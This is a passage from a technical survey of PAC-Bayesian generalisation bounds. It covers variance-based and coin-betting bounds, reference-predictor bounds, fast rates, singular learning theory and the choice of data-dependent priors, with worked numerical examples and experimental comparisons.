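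When the complexity term is moderate, direct optimisation works. *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* (Reeb et al., 2018) derives the slopes of the inverse by differentiating kl(q, p) = c. The slope with respect to c is p(1 − p)/(p − q), and the slope with respect to the training loss is the same expression times ln(p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))). *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) prints the second slope with the wrong sign, which would make the bound fall as the training loss rises.

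The ratio of slopes in the table is the λ of the Gibbs posterior towards which training with the objective moves the learner, and it shows how a loose objective can mislead training. In the running example, one unit of complexity counts as much as 3.54 units of training loss in the square-root bound, but only 1.36 in the binary KL bound, so training with the looser bound keeps the posterior closer to the prior.

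Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained the same small image-recognition network with six bounds as objectives and evaluated every posterior with the binary KL bound. Training on the binary KL bound gave an upper limit of 16.9% on the error rate, compared with 17.5% for the linear form, 19.8% for the mixed-rate bound, 20.9% for Rivasplata's, 21.2% for Thiemann's and 23.7% for the square-root bound. The posterior trained with Thiemann's bound had a smaller divergence than the one trained with the binary KL bound, but a higher training error (11.1% compared with 6.7%).

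The experiment used one network and one data set. Rivasplata's and Thiemann's bounds have the same minimum, yet their results differ by 0.3 percentage points, so differences of that size may reflect the training procedure. The gap of about four points between Thiemann's bound and the binary KL bound is much larger.

The learner can train with one objective and evaluate the final posterior with a different bound, as long as that bound holds for all posteriors. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train with simpler objectives and evaluate the result with the binary KL bound. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) likewise alternates between optimising λ and the posterior in a simplified objective, then evaluates the final posterior with its original bound.

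## Bounds that use the measured variance of the loss

McAllester's theorem uses the average loss in place of the average squared loss, which makes the bound looser than necessary when the loss is steady but not small. The bounds in this section instead depend on how much the loss varies over the training examples. Losses again lie between 0 and 1, and comparisons use the same c for every bound unless they mention its logarithmic term.

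### The empirical Bernstein inequality

Suppose first that the rule is fixed in advance and the learner knows the variance V of its loss. Bennett's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L ≤ L̂ + √( 2V·ln(1/δ) / N ) + ln(1/δ) / (3N).

When V is small, the slow term nearly vanishes and the penalty shrinks almost as 1/N. But the learner does not know V. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, put the sample variance V̂ in its place:

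L ≤ L̂ + √( 2V̂·ln(2/δ) / N ) + 7·ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)).

Their proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true standard deviation exceeds the measured one by at most √(2·ln(1/δ)/(N − 1)). Substituting this into Bennett's inequality, with δ/2 used for each of the two bounds, adds at most 2·ln(2/δ)/(N − 1) to the last term. Adding the coefficient 2 to the 1/3 already in Bennett's last term gives 7/3.

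For a single rule whose losses have a standard deviation of 0.05, with N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the variance-based penalty is 0.0022, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.0122. With 100 examples, the two penalties are proportionally closer, at 0.100 and 0.122, because the last term of the variance-based penalty dominates and does not depend on the variance.

Maurer and Pontil also turn the inequality into a learning method, which minimises the training loss plus a multiple of √(V̂/N). Between two rules with the same training loss, it chooses the one whose loss varies less across the training examples. If the loss of some optimal rule has zero variance, the method's loss approaches the best possible at the rate 1/N. They give an example of this kind in which minimising the training loss alone cannot achieve a rate faster than 1/√N.

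### Averaging the variance over the posterior

Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin carried the inequality over to randomised predictors in 2013. Jang, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, derive a version that agrees with theirs up to constants. Let V̂(h) be the variance of rule h's losses on the sample, measured around h's own training loss, and let V̂(Q) be the average of V̂(h) over rules drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior with c below 1/2 satisfies

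L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + ( √(2c·V̂(Q)) + 2c ) / (1 − 2c).

The numerator of c contains an extra term of about ln √(πN), which is 5.2 for N = 10,000.

V̂(Q) is computed by finding the variance of each rule's loss first and then averaging those variances over the rules. If two classifiers are each wrong on half of the examples, one exactly where the other is right, a randomised predictor that picks between them with even odds has an expected loss of 1/2 on every example. But each classifier's own loss has a variance of 1/4, so V̂(Q) is 1/4. Differences between the rules' average losses do not contribute to V̂(Q). If half of the rules always have a loss of 0.2 and the other half always have a loss of 0.4, V̂(Q) is zero.

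The next table takes a training loss of 0.3 and c = 0.01, and assumes that every rule has the same standard deviation.

| Standard deviation | Empirical Bernstein | Binary KL | McAllester, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.320 | 0.367 | 0.388 |
| 0.05 | 0.328 | 0.367 | 0.388 |
| 0.1 | 0.335 | 0.367 | 0.388 |
| 0.2 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.388 |
| 0.46 (error rate) | 0.387 | 0.367 | 0.388 |

The empirical Bernstein bound is the smallest until the standard deviation reaches about 0.32. Above that, the binary KL bound is smaller.

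### McAllester's argument that little can be gained

McAllester considers the most favourable case, in which a rule's sample variance is exactly zero. For a countable set of rules, he proves that with probability at least 1 − δ every such rule satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + L_max·( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (N − 1).

The proof uses the first example to set a reference loss for each rule h. An outlier for h is any example on which h has a different loss, and μ is the probability of drawing one. The other N − 1 examples contain no outlier with probability (1 − μ)^(N−1), which is at most e^(−(N−1)μ). If μ is larger than the theorem's fraction without L_max, this probability is below δP(h), and a union bound extends the argument to all rules. An outlier can raise the loss by at most L_max, so the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most L_max·μ.

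A penalty of order c therefore remains even when the loss does not vary at all in the sample. This penalty is necessary because rare outliers can be absent from the sample. If a fixed rule has an outlying loss on 3 of every 10,000 examples on average, a sample of 10,000 will contain none of these outliers about 5% of the time. McAllester concludes that no argument based on a union bound over the prior can do substantially better.

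He then compares this best case with the ordinary Occam bound. At λ = 1 the Occam bound is 2(L̂ + c), which is at most about twice the best case. When the training loss is much larger than c, a large λ brings the two bounds close together.

The zero-variance bound is only slightly smaller than the Occam bound, but its penalty, the amount by which it exceeds the training loss, is much smaller. With a training loss of 0.3 and c = 0.001, the Occam bound is 0.3255 at its best λ, 12.8, and the zero-variance bound is 0.301. The Occam bound is 8% larger, but its penalty is 0.0255, about 25 times the zero-variance penalty of 0.001. With ten times as much data and the same divergence, the bounds are 0.3078 and 0.3001. Their ratio is now closer to 1, but the ratio of the penalties has grown to 78, because the Occam penalty shrinks as 1/√N and the zero-variance penalty as 1/N.

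McAllester judges by the ratio, as he did when he advised keeping λ below 10. That is reasonable for estimating roughly how large the loss is. But a penalty of 0.0255 is too large for telling apart two predictors whose losses differ by 0.01, and measuring the variance can help a great deal there.

### Betting against a proposed true loss

Jang and colleagues obtain the empirical Bernstein bound by loosening a stronger result that does not require computing a variance. They imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on whether a rule's loss on the next example will be above or below a proposed value m. If the gambler stakes a fraction β of their wealth, an example with loss x multiplies that wealth by 1 + β(x − m). A negative β is a bet that the loss will be below m.

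If m is the rule's true loss, the game is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence of bets, the wealth then has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. A value of m at which the gambler would have become rich is therefore implausible. Let W(h, m) be the largest final wealth that any constant β would have produced on the sample. Nobody can know the best β in advance, but there is a betting strategy whose wealth is smaller by a factor of only about √(πN). The change-of-measure lemma then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q,

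E_Q[ ln W(h, L(h)) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + (about) ln √(πN).

The bound on L(Q) is the largest average of proposed losses that satisfies this inequality. Jang and colleagues show that finding this maximum is a convex problem, so standard software can solve it when the set of rules is finite.

Suppose a rule loses exactly 0.3 on every example, so the measured variance is zero. For a proposed m above 0.3, the best bet multiplies the wealth by 0.7/(1 − m) each time. The largest plausible m is therefore 1 − 0.7·e^(−c), which is 0.3007 for c = 0.001. This is slightly below McAllester's 0.301, because an outlier's loss can exceed 0.3 by at most 0.7.

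For error rates, ln W(h, m) equals N·kl(L̂(h), m). The bound then differs from the binary KL bound only by averaging the divergence over the rules instead of computing it at their average losses. It is never looser than the binary KL bound, apart from a constant inside the logarithm.

The square-root, binary KL and empirical Bernstein bounds all follow from a single inequality, so they hold on the same samples and for all sample sizes at once. A learner can therefore report the smallest of the three without dividing δ among them, and can keep adding data until the bound is low enough.

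The gains were measured in simulations with a few rules and fixed distributions P and Q, where the new bounds consistently gave narrower intervals than the older ones for sample sizes from 2 to 32,768. With continuous parameters, the learner has to estimate the average over Q by drawing rules at random, and the proposed correction for this effectively multiplies the complexity by e, about 2.7. No formula is known for the posterior that minimises the bound, so the simple Gibbs posterior may not be the best choice.

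### Replacing the KL divergence

Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, keep the betting argument and change the measure of distance between P and Q. Their divergence, named ZCP after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis, is

ZCP(Q, P) = E_P[ |r − 1|·√( ln(1 + k²(r − 1)²) ) ], where r = Q(h)/P(h).

In the counterpart of the square-root bound, k = √(2N)/δ. Up to logarithmic terms, ZCP is at most √(KL·TV) + TV, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of rules. TV never exceeds 1, so the new bound is never worse in order of magnitude than one with √KL. It is better when Q moves only a little probability, but to rules that were extremely unlikely under the prior.

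One of their examples has two rules, and the posterior gives weight p to one whose prior weight is p·e^(−1/p²). For p = 0.01 the KL divergence is 100 nats, but TV is only 0.01, so their product is 1. Using this product instead of the KL divergence makes the square root ten times smaller, but the constants cancel nearly all of that gain. With N = 10,000 and an overall failure probability of 0.05, the new penalty is 0.070 and the square-root penalty is 0.074. At p = 0.001 the KL divergence is 1,000 nats, and the new penalty is still 0.070 while the square-root penalty rises to 0.225.

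A learner could get much the same benefit with the old bound by moving the 1% of weight to the other rule, which changes the loss by at most 0.01 and removes nearly all of the divergence. The new bound also offers little gain for the kind of posteriors used with neural networks. For example, if a Gaussian posterior has the same unit variance as the prior and its centre is 14 units away, the KL divergence is 98 nats and TV is almost exactly 1.

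Kuzborskij and colleagues also prove empirical Bernstein and binary KL bounds with the new divergence, but the improvement is weaker than for the square-root bound. Up to logarithms, these bounds replace KL with KL·√TV, while the square-root bound replaces it with KL·TV. Whether this gap is necessary is an open question.

### Why error rates gain so little

For a classifier with training error rate L̂(h), the sample variance of the loss is L̂(h)(1 − L̂(h)), up to a factor of N/(N − 1). The training loss therefore determines the sample variance, which is near zero only if the classifier is almost always right or almost always wrong on the training data.

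For a zero-one loss, the binary KL bound already makes full use of the variance. For small c it is approximately L̂ + √(2c·L̂(1 − L̂)), and Tolstikhin and Seldin's empirical Bernstein bound has the same square root with a larger remainder. In the running example, with a training loss of 0.03 and c = 0.01, the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.075, compared with 0.0606 for the binary KL bound and 0.0665 for McAllester's. Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, also found the empirical Bernstein bound looser than the binary KL bound on each of eight standard classification data sets.

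### Subtracting the loss of a reference predictor

Mhammedi and colleagues made the measured variance smaller by subtracting the loss of a reference predictor g on each example. Some examples are hard for every sensible predictor, perhaps because their labels are wrong. Two good predictors will both fail on them, so the difference between their losses is zero there. The variance of this difference can therefore be tiny even when both error rates are 20%.

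Their inequality needs a reference that does not depend on the examples in the bound. Biggs and Guedj (2022), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds by Leveraging Example Difficulty*, restate it in a form that reads as follows for a single reference and a λ > 1 fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

L(Q) − L(g) ≤ L̂(Q) − L̂(g) + a·S(Q) + λc, where a = −λ·ln(1 − 1/λ) − 1.

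S(Q) is the squared difference between a rule's loss and the reference's loss, averaged over the sample and over Q. For large λ the factor a is close to 1/(2λ). (The appendix of Biggs and Guedj prints it with the wrong sign, which would make the bound fall as the differences grow.)

The proof rests on an inequality for any x ≤ 1 and 0 < η < 1:

exp( −ηx − ( −ln(1 − η) − η )·x² ) ≤ 1 − ηx.

Let X be the difference in losses on a random example. Averaging over X and using 1 − y ≤ e^(−y) shows that the mean of exp(η(E[X] − X − aX²)) is at most 1, with η = 1/λ. The rest of the proof follows McAllester's. The inequality is called "un-expected" because it uses the observed X² where Bernstein's classical inequality uses the expected value of X². The learner therefore doesn't need to estimate the variance separately.

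To bound L(Q) itself, the learner must add a bound on L(g). This adds little, because g is a single fixed predictor and its bound has no KL term. Suppose a randomised classifier and a reference g each get 20% of 10,000 examples wrong, but their losses differ on only 1% of the examples. The KL divergence is 97 nats, and δ = 0.05 is split evenly between the two bounds. At λ = 2, the bound on the difference adds 0.024 to the training loss. The bound on the reference's loss, from the same inequality at λ = 16, adds 0.012. The total is 0.236, compared with 0.262 for the binary KL bound with its logarithmic term.

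In practice a good reference has to come from data. Mhammedi and colleagues train one reference on each half of the sample and score it on the other half. S(Q) is then small if the learning method is stable, meaning that training on half of the data leads to errors on mostly the same examples as training on all of it. The part of the bound that concerns the references still shrinks only as 1/√N when their errors do not vanish. It dominates in large samples, but it does not grow with the size of the model.

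### Counting disagreements

For error rates, the difference in losses is always 1, −1 or 0, so Biggs and Guedj replace the squared difference with exact counts. They record the shares of examples on which only the rule errs and on which only the reference errs, and the remainder. A three-way version of the binary KL bound limits the divergence between these shares and their true values to (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2N/δ))/N. The learner then finds the largest difference between the first two true shares that this limit allows. In the example above, with the disagreements split evenly, the penalty for the difference falls from 0.024 to 0.020. With a binary KL limit on the reference's loss, the total is 0.231.

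They also avoid setting data aside. The reference for example i is a predictor trained on the i − 1 examples before it, so every example counts towards N. Mhammedi and colleagues had suggested such running references but considered them too computationally demanding to test. Biggs and Guedj retrain theirs after every 150 examples.

Both groups tested regularised logistic regression with Gaussian noise on its weights, on the same eight data sets. The last column of the table comes from Mhammedi and colleagues, whose un-expected bound also used priors learned from each half of the data. The other columns come from Biggs and Guedj, who used a fixed prior.

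| Data set | Training examples | Binary KL | Un-expected Bernstein | Counted disagreements | Un-expected Bernstein, learned priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 244 | 0.415 | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.521 |
| Breast cancer | 560 | 0.139 | 0.208 | 0.164 | 0.185 |
| TicTacToe | 766 | 0.214 | 0.369 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Banknote | 1,098 | 0.129 | 0.192 | 0.136 | 0.125 |
| kr-vs-kp | 2,556 | 0.167 | 0.247 | 0.164 | 0.108 |
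| Spambase | 3,680 | 0.324 | 0.501 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Mushroom | 6,500 | 0.055 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.018 |
| Adult | 24,130 | 0.234 | 0.384 | 0.211 | 0.195 |

In the comparison by Mhammedi and colleagues, their un-expected bound is tighter than the binary KL bound on six of the eight data sets. But the binary KL bound had a fixed prior and the un-expected bound had a better one, so the result mixes the effect of the reference with that of the prior. With a fixed prior for both, the un-expected bound is looser on every data set. Most of the published advantage therefore seems to come from the priors.

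Counting disagreements gives a modest gain of its own. The resulting bound is tighter than the binary KL bound on three data sets and nearly equal to it on Mushroom. The best result is on Adult, the largest data set, where the bound falls from 23.4% to 21.1% and the test error is 17.0%. On the small data sets, the early references are too poor to make the same mistakes as the final predictor.

### Convergence to the best predictor

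In much of statistics, "fast rate" instead means that a learning method's excess loss shrinks as 1/N. The excess loss of a rule h is Δ(h) = L(h) − L(h*), where h* is the rule in the set with the lowest true loss. A learner cannot compute the excess loss, because L(h*) is unknown. A fast rate in this sense describes how quickly a method's loss approaches that of the best available rule, even if that rule makes many errors.

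Whether a fast rate is possible depends on the problem. The usual requirement is the Bernstein condition, which Mhammedi and colleagues state as follows. There are constants B > 0 and β between 0 and 1 such that every rule h satisfies

E[ (loss of h − loss of h*)² ] ≤ B·Δ(h)^β.

With β = 1, a rule whose loss is close to the minimum must also behave much like h* on individual examples. The condition is uninformative when β = 0, because every bounded loss satisfies it. Suppose there are two classes, and each label is the prediction of h*, flipped independently with probability 0.1. A rule that disagrees with h* on a fraction d of the inputs has an average squared difference of d and an excess loss of 0.8d, so the condition holds with β = 1 and B = 1.25.

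The proof of the 1/N rate is McAllester's proof with the excess loss in place of the loss. There, the average squared loss was at most the average loss. Here, the average squared difference is at most B times the excess. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, express the assumption in a form that fits the proof directly. Let X be the loss of h minus the loss of h* on a random example. For some constant K and all t close enough to zero, they require

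E[ exp( t(X − Δ(h)) ) ] ≤ exp( t²·K·Δ(h)/2 ).

For losses between 0 and 1, the Bernstein condition with β = 1 implies this for |t| ≤ 1, with K about 1.44B. Setting t = −1/λ and repeating Steps 2 to 4 of the theorem's proof gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q,

Δ(Q) ≤ ( L̂(Q) − L̂(h*) + λc ) / (1 − K/(2λ)).

This is McAllester's theorem with excess losses, and at K = 1 the denominator is also the same. It holds for a fixed λ larger than K/2, provided 1/λ is in the allowed range of t.

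The learner does not know L̂(h*), but it does not depend on Q, so the Gibbs posterior Q_λ minimises the right-hand side. Its value there is therefore no larger than for a posterior that puts all its weight on h*, for which the difference in training losses is zero. Hence

Δ(Q_λ) ≤ λ·( ln(1/P(h*)) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( (1 − K/(2λ))·N ).

With λ held constant, the right-hand side shrinks as 1/N, however large L(h*) is. In the example with flipped labels, with 1,000 rules, an even prior, N = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and λ = 2, the expected loss of the Gibbs posterior is at most 0.0036 above the loss of the best rule. McAllester's bound gives a much less precise certificate for the same learner. With a training loss of 0.1 and all the weight on one rule, the bound on the error rate is 11.5% even at the best λ.

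This result is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that a fixed trade-off parameter can leave a permanent excess. λ must exceed K/2, and K depends on the problem. B and K are large when many rules are nearly as good as h* but err on different examples, so no single λ is large enough for every problem.

For β between 0 and 1, the excess loss shrinks roughly as N^(−1/(2−β)), which is N^(−2/3) for β = 1/2. Mhammedi and colleagues show that the KL divergence term in their bound can also shrink at this rate, even when the training loss stays well above zero. In such cases, the corresponding term in the earlier bounds shrinks at best as 1/√N.

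### Gibbs posteriors and the number of parameters

If the rules have continuous parameters, a posterior that puts all its weight on h* has an infinite divergence from the prior. The posterior has to spread over a small region of nearly optimal parameters, and the divergence then depends on how much prior weight that region has. In an ordinary model with d parameters, the divergence grows as (d/2)·ln N, which would make the bound useless for a large neural network.

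Wang and Yang obtain a smaller number with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings represent the same function. For the Gibbs posterior, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

Δ(Q_λ) ≤ 2λ·( ρ·ln N + ln(2/δ) + C ) / ( (1 − K/(2λ))·N ).

C does not depend on N. As ε falls, the prior weight of the parameters with excess loss below ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^ρ, where ρ is the real log canonical threshold. If the excess loss is θ², these parameters form an interval with width proportional to √ε, so ρ is 1/2. A parameter that does not affect the loss adds nothing to ρ. For two parameters with excess loss θ₁²θ₂², ρ is 1/2 rather than 1, because either parameter can take any value when the other is zero.

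One application is recovering a matrix from a few noisy entries. Suppose the matrix has 1,000 rows and 20 columns and a true rank of 2, and the learner models it as the product of a 1,000 × 10 matrix and a 10 × 20 matrix. The model has 10,200 parameters, and the formula gives ρ = 1,090, much less than half the parameter count (5,100). For ReLU networks, ρ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that represents the true function. If a network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output can represent that function, ρ is at most 30.5, however large the trained network is.

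These results do not yet explain why large networks work well in practice. The data must come from a network of the assumed kind plus noise, and the proofs work only for very cautious values of λ. For squared loss with predictions between −1 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, K is 33, so λ must be above 16.5. The constant C can also be far larger than the term with ρ. For matrices, the upper bound on C grows as the square of the inner dimension times the number of rows plus columns, times a logarithm. In the example, this product is 102,000 before the logarithm, while ρ·ln N is about 15,000 with a million observations.

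## How the prior decides the size of the bound

In the running example, with losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 training examples and a training loss of 0.03, the divergence accounts for 97 of the 100 nats in the numerator of c. A prior closer to the final posterior would remove many of those nats. No prior is close to the posterior in every problem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) that a preference among rules protects against overfitting only if it suits the problem.

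### The average posterior is the best prior

Suppose a learning method turns each sample S into a posterior Q_S. The average posterior Q̄ gives each rule the weight that it receives on average over all samples of size N:

Q̄(h) = E_S[ Q_S(h) ].

For any prior P, the average divergence splits into two parts:

E_S[ KL(Q_S‖P) ] = E_S[ KL(Q_S‖Q̄) ] + KL(Q̄‖P).

To prove this, we write ln(Q_S/P) as ln(Q_S/Q̄) + ln(Q̄/P), then average over rules drawn from Q_S and over samples S. A rule drawn from Q_S for a random S has the distribution Q̄, so ln(Q̄/P) averages to KL(Q̄‖P).

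Only the second part depends on P, and it is zero when P equals Q̄. The best prior for a given learning method is therefore its own average posterior, an observation that McAllester credits to Langford. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) calls this the oracle prior because computing it requires the unknown data distribution. The oracle prior exactly minimises the average of McAllester's bound because that bound is linear in the divergence. For a bound with the divergence under a square root, it minimises only an upper limit on the average.

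The remaining part is the mutual information between the sample and the rule, which is the average number of nats of information the drawn rule gives about the sample. Suppose a learner has 1,000 rules and an even prior, and picks rule A on half of all samples and rule B on the other half. The divergence is always ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Of this, 6.2 nats arise because the prior spreads weight over 998 rules the learner never picks. The other 0.7 nats, or ln 2, are the mutual information.

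With Gaussian noise, the split can be written in terms of variance. If the posterior adds noise of variance 1 to a learned weight vector w_S, and the prior adds the same noise to a fixed centre, the average divergence is half the average squared distance from w_S to that centre. The best centre is therefore the average of w_S over samples. For example, the squared length of w_S might average 194, of which 174 is the squared length of the average vector and 20 is the variance around it. The average divergence is then 97 nats for a prior centred at zero and 10 nats for one centred at the average vector.

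### The training-variance bound

McAllester replaces P with Q̄ and obtains the training-variance bound. For every λ > 1/2,

E_S[L(Q_S)] ≤ ( E_S[L̂(Q_S)] + (λ/N)·E_S[KL(Q_S‖Q̄)] ) / (1 − 1/(2λ)).

The proof follows that of the main theorem, except that it averages over samples instead of applying Markov's inequality, so the bound has no ln(1/δ) term. The averages on the right-hand side do not depend on the observed sample, so the inequality holds at the best λ without any correction.

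A version for a single sample follows from the main theorem, because Q̄ does not depend on the sample and is therefore a valid prior. In the Gaussian example, centring the prior on the average vector lowers c from 0.01 to 0.0013 and the bound at λ = 2 from 0.067 to 0.043.

The learner cannot compute this number, because Q̄ is an average over all the samples the learner might have drawn, and the learner has only one. Estimating Q̄ well would take many fresh samples, which the learner could use for training or testing instead. McAllester reads the bound as an argument for methods that reduce variation between samples, such as bagging, which averages predictors trained on random resamples of the data. But he knows of no learning method that minimises the training-variance bound.

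### A bound for the Gibbs posterior without a divergence

For the Gibbs posterior Q_λ, McAllester removes the divergence altogether. The derivation, which he adapts from Catoni, compares Q_λ with a distribution that uses true losses in place of training losses:

P_λ(h) = P(h)·e^(−N·L(h)/λ) / Z′_λ, where Z′_λ = E_P[ e^(−N·L(h)/λ) ].

Like Q̄, P_λ can serve as a prior in the proof. The logarithm of the ratio is

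ln( Q_λ(h)/P_λ(h) ) = (N/λ)·( L(h) − L̂(h) ) + ln Z′_λ − ln Z_λ.

The quantity ln Z_λ is a convex function of the training losses. By Jensen's inequality its average over samples is at least its value at the average losses, which is ln Z′_λ. The last two terms therefore contribute at most zero on average, and

E_S[KL(Q_λ‖P_λ)] ≤ (N/λ)·( E_S[L(Q_λ)] − E_S[L̂(Q_λ)] ).

The next step applies the averaged form of the theorem with prior P_λ. Its parameter need not equal the λ of the posterior, and McAllester sets it to λ/2. After substituting the limit on the divergence, this gives

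(1 − 1/λ)·E_S[L(Q_λ)] ≤ E_S[L̂(Q_λ)] + ½·( E_S[L(Q_λ)] − E_S[L̂(Q_λ)] ).

Collecting terms yields, for λ > 2,

E_S[L(Q_λ)] ≤ E_S[L̂(Q_λ)] / (1 − 2/λ).

Among all multiples of λ, one half gives the smallest factor. With λ itself the training loss cancels, and the inequality says nothing.

At λ = 10, the expected true loss is at most 1.25 times the expected training loss, whatever the prior, the sample size or the number of rules. This does not mean that the loss is low. The prior still affects the training loss, because Q_λ gives up some fit to stay near P. Since Q_λ minimises L̂(Q) + (λ/N)·KL(Q‖P), every rule h satisfies

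E_S[L(Q_λ)] ≤ ( L(h) + (λ/N)·ln(1/P(h)) ) / (1 − 2/λ).

With 1,000 rules, an even prior, N = 10,000 and λ = 10, the expected loss is at most 0.134 if the best rule has a loss of 0.1.

In the coin-flip example from the first section, there is nothing to learn and the true loss is 1/2. With 1,000 rules, ten examples and λ = 10, the expected training loss must therefore be at least 0.4. It is about 0.475, because each mistake reduces a rule's weight by less than 10%. The Gibbs posterior avoids overfitting here because it hardly learns from the examples. Part of the gap between 0.4 and 0.475 comes from slack in the proof, which McAllester calls somewhat loose.

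The result concerns an average over samples. For the sample at hand, McAllester proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(Q_λ) ≤ [ L̂(Q_λ) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) + λ·ln(2/δ)/N ] / (1 − 2/λ).

A learner can compute this version of the bound. With a training loss of 0.03, N = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and λ = 10, the bound is 0.059, however far Q_λ is from P. The learner must fix λ in advance and use the exact Gibbs posterior.

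### Localised priors

P_λ is a localised prior, meaning it shifts the weight of P towards rules with low true loss. The learner never needs to compute P_λ, because the derivation replaces the divergence term involving it with losses.

Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, instead use as prior a Gibbs distribution computed from the same sample as the bound. The usual proof needs a fixed prior only to limit the exponential moment, and they limit it through stability instead: changing one example alters a Gibbs distribution only slightly if λ is large. In McAllester's notation, with Q_λ as the prior, every learning method satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

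L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + ( KL(Q‖Q_λ) + 2 + ln((1 + √e)/δ) )/√N + 4/λ.

The last term shrinks only if λ grows with the sample. With N = 10,000 and λ = 10, the penalty is 0.46 even when Q equals Q_λ. McAllester's formula gives a far smaller value when the Gibbs posterior has a low training loss, but it does not apply to other posteriors.

### Learning the prior on part of the sample

A more practical approach is to split the sample, training the prior on m examples and evaluating the bound on the other N − m. Given the first m examples, the prior is fixed before the rest arrive, so the theorem applies with N − m in place of N. The posterior may still use all N examples. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* traces the technique to Matthias Seeger, and *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states the corresponding binary KL bound.

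Holding back half the sample to choose the prior doubles the amount that each remaining nat of divergence adds to the bound. In the running example, the bound improves only if the divergence falls from 97 to below 47. Whether it falls that far depends on how well the m held-back examples predict the final posterior.

Extending the Gaussian example shows the trade-off. Suppose w_S is an average of N independent contributions, one per example, and the prior is centred on the average of the first m. The expected divergence is then 100,000·(1/m − 1/N) nats. The table uses this expected divergence and a fixed training loss of 0.03.

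| Centre of the prior | Examples in the bound | Divergence | c | Bound at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10,000 | 97 | 0.0100 | 0.067 |
| First 1,000 examples | 9,000 | 90 | 0.0103 | 0.068 |
| First 2,000 | 8,000 | 40 | 0.0054 | 0.054 |
| First 5,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.0026 | 0.047 |
| First 6,500 | 3,500 | 5.4 | 0.0024 | 0.046 |
| First 9,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.0041 | 0.051 |
| True average vector | 10,000 | 10 | 0.0013 | 0.043 |

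A prior learned on 1,000 examples is too noisy to justify taking those examples away from the bound. The best split uses about 6,500 examples for the prior and gives a bound close to the value that a learner could reach only by knowing the data distribution. Beyond that point, few examples remain for the bound, and ln(1/δ) divided by their number dominates.

One might expect the last row to be a limit that no held-back data can beat. Dziugaite and colleagues show that this is false in general. Let I be the mutual information between the rule and the full sample, and let I_m be what remains of it once the first m examples are known. If both bounds use the best possible prior and the training loss is the same on both parts, holding back data helps on average exactly when

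I/N − I_m/(N − m) ≥ ln(1/δ)·m/(N(N − m)).

In the averaging example, the left side is zero if the prior is Gaussian, because each example influences the weights equally. The left side can be large when early examples influence the weights more than late ones.

One illustration is a linear classifier trained on 100 examples. Most of the input coordinates are pure noise. The learner passes through the data once and multiplies the contribution of example t by 1/t, so the first 24 examples account for about 98% of the variance that the data add to the noise coordinates. With the best prior that uses no data, the average bound is above 1 and so vacuous. Using those 24 examples to choose the prior lowers the average bound to about 0.15.

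### What experiments found

Dziugaite and colleagues then tested priors of this kind on neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small batches of examples. They centred a Gaussian prior on the weights learned from the first part of the data and a Gaussian posterior on the weights learned from all of it. Both training runs began with the same examples in the same order, and they found that most of the variation in the final weights arose early in training.

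On MNIST, the best bound on the error rate was about 11%, down from 46% for the best earlier published bound. On all three combinations of network and data set, the best bound used some data to choose the prior. Training to a lower training error made the bounds looser, apparently because the extra steps moved the weights in directions that the prior could not predict.

They also trained posteriors by minimising the bound itself. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the best randomised predictor had an error rate of about 20% and a bound of about 23%. Ordinary training of the same network gave an error rate of about 16%. The randomised predictor's error kept falling as the share of data used for the prior rose to around 90%.

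With so much data in the prior, most of the learning happens before the bound applies. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) checks how much the posterior contributes by applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to a data-dependent prior. The comparison indicates that existing bounds of this type are strong almost entirely because the prior already predicts well. Such a bound can certify that a network works on new data, but it explains little about why training on the first part of the data succeeded.

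Dziugaite and colleagues accept a similar distinction. They think a learner who wants only a small bound should use most of any extra data for training and keep a little for a test. They themselves use extra data to study how predictable the training process is.

### Private priors

Differential privacy lets the learner use every example both to choose the prior and to compute the bound. A randomised algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. A prior chosen by such an algorithm can depend only weakly on each example.

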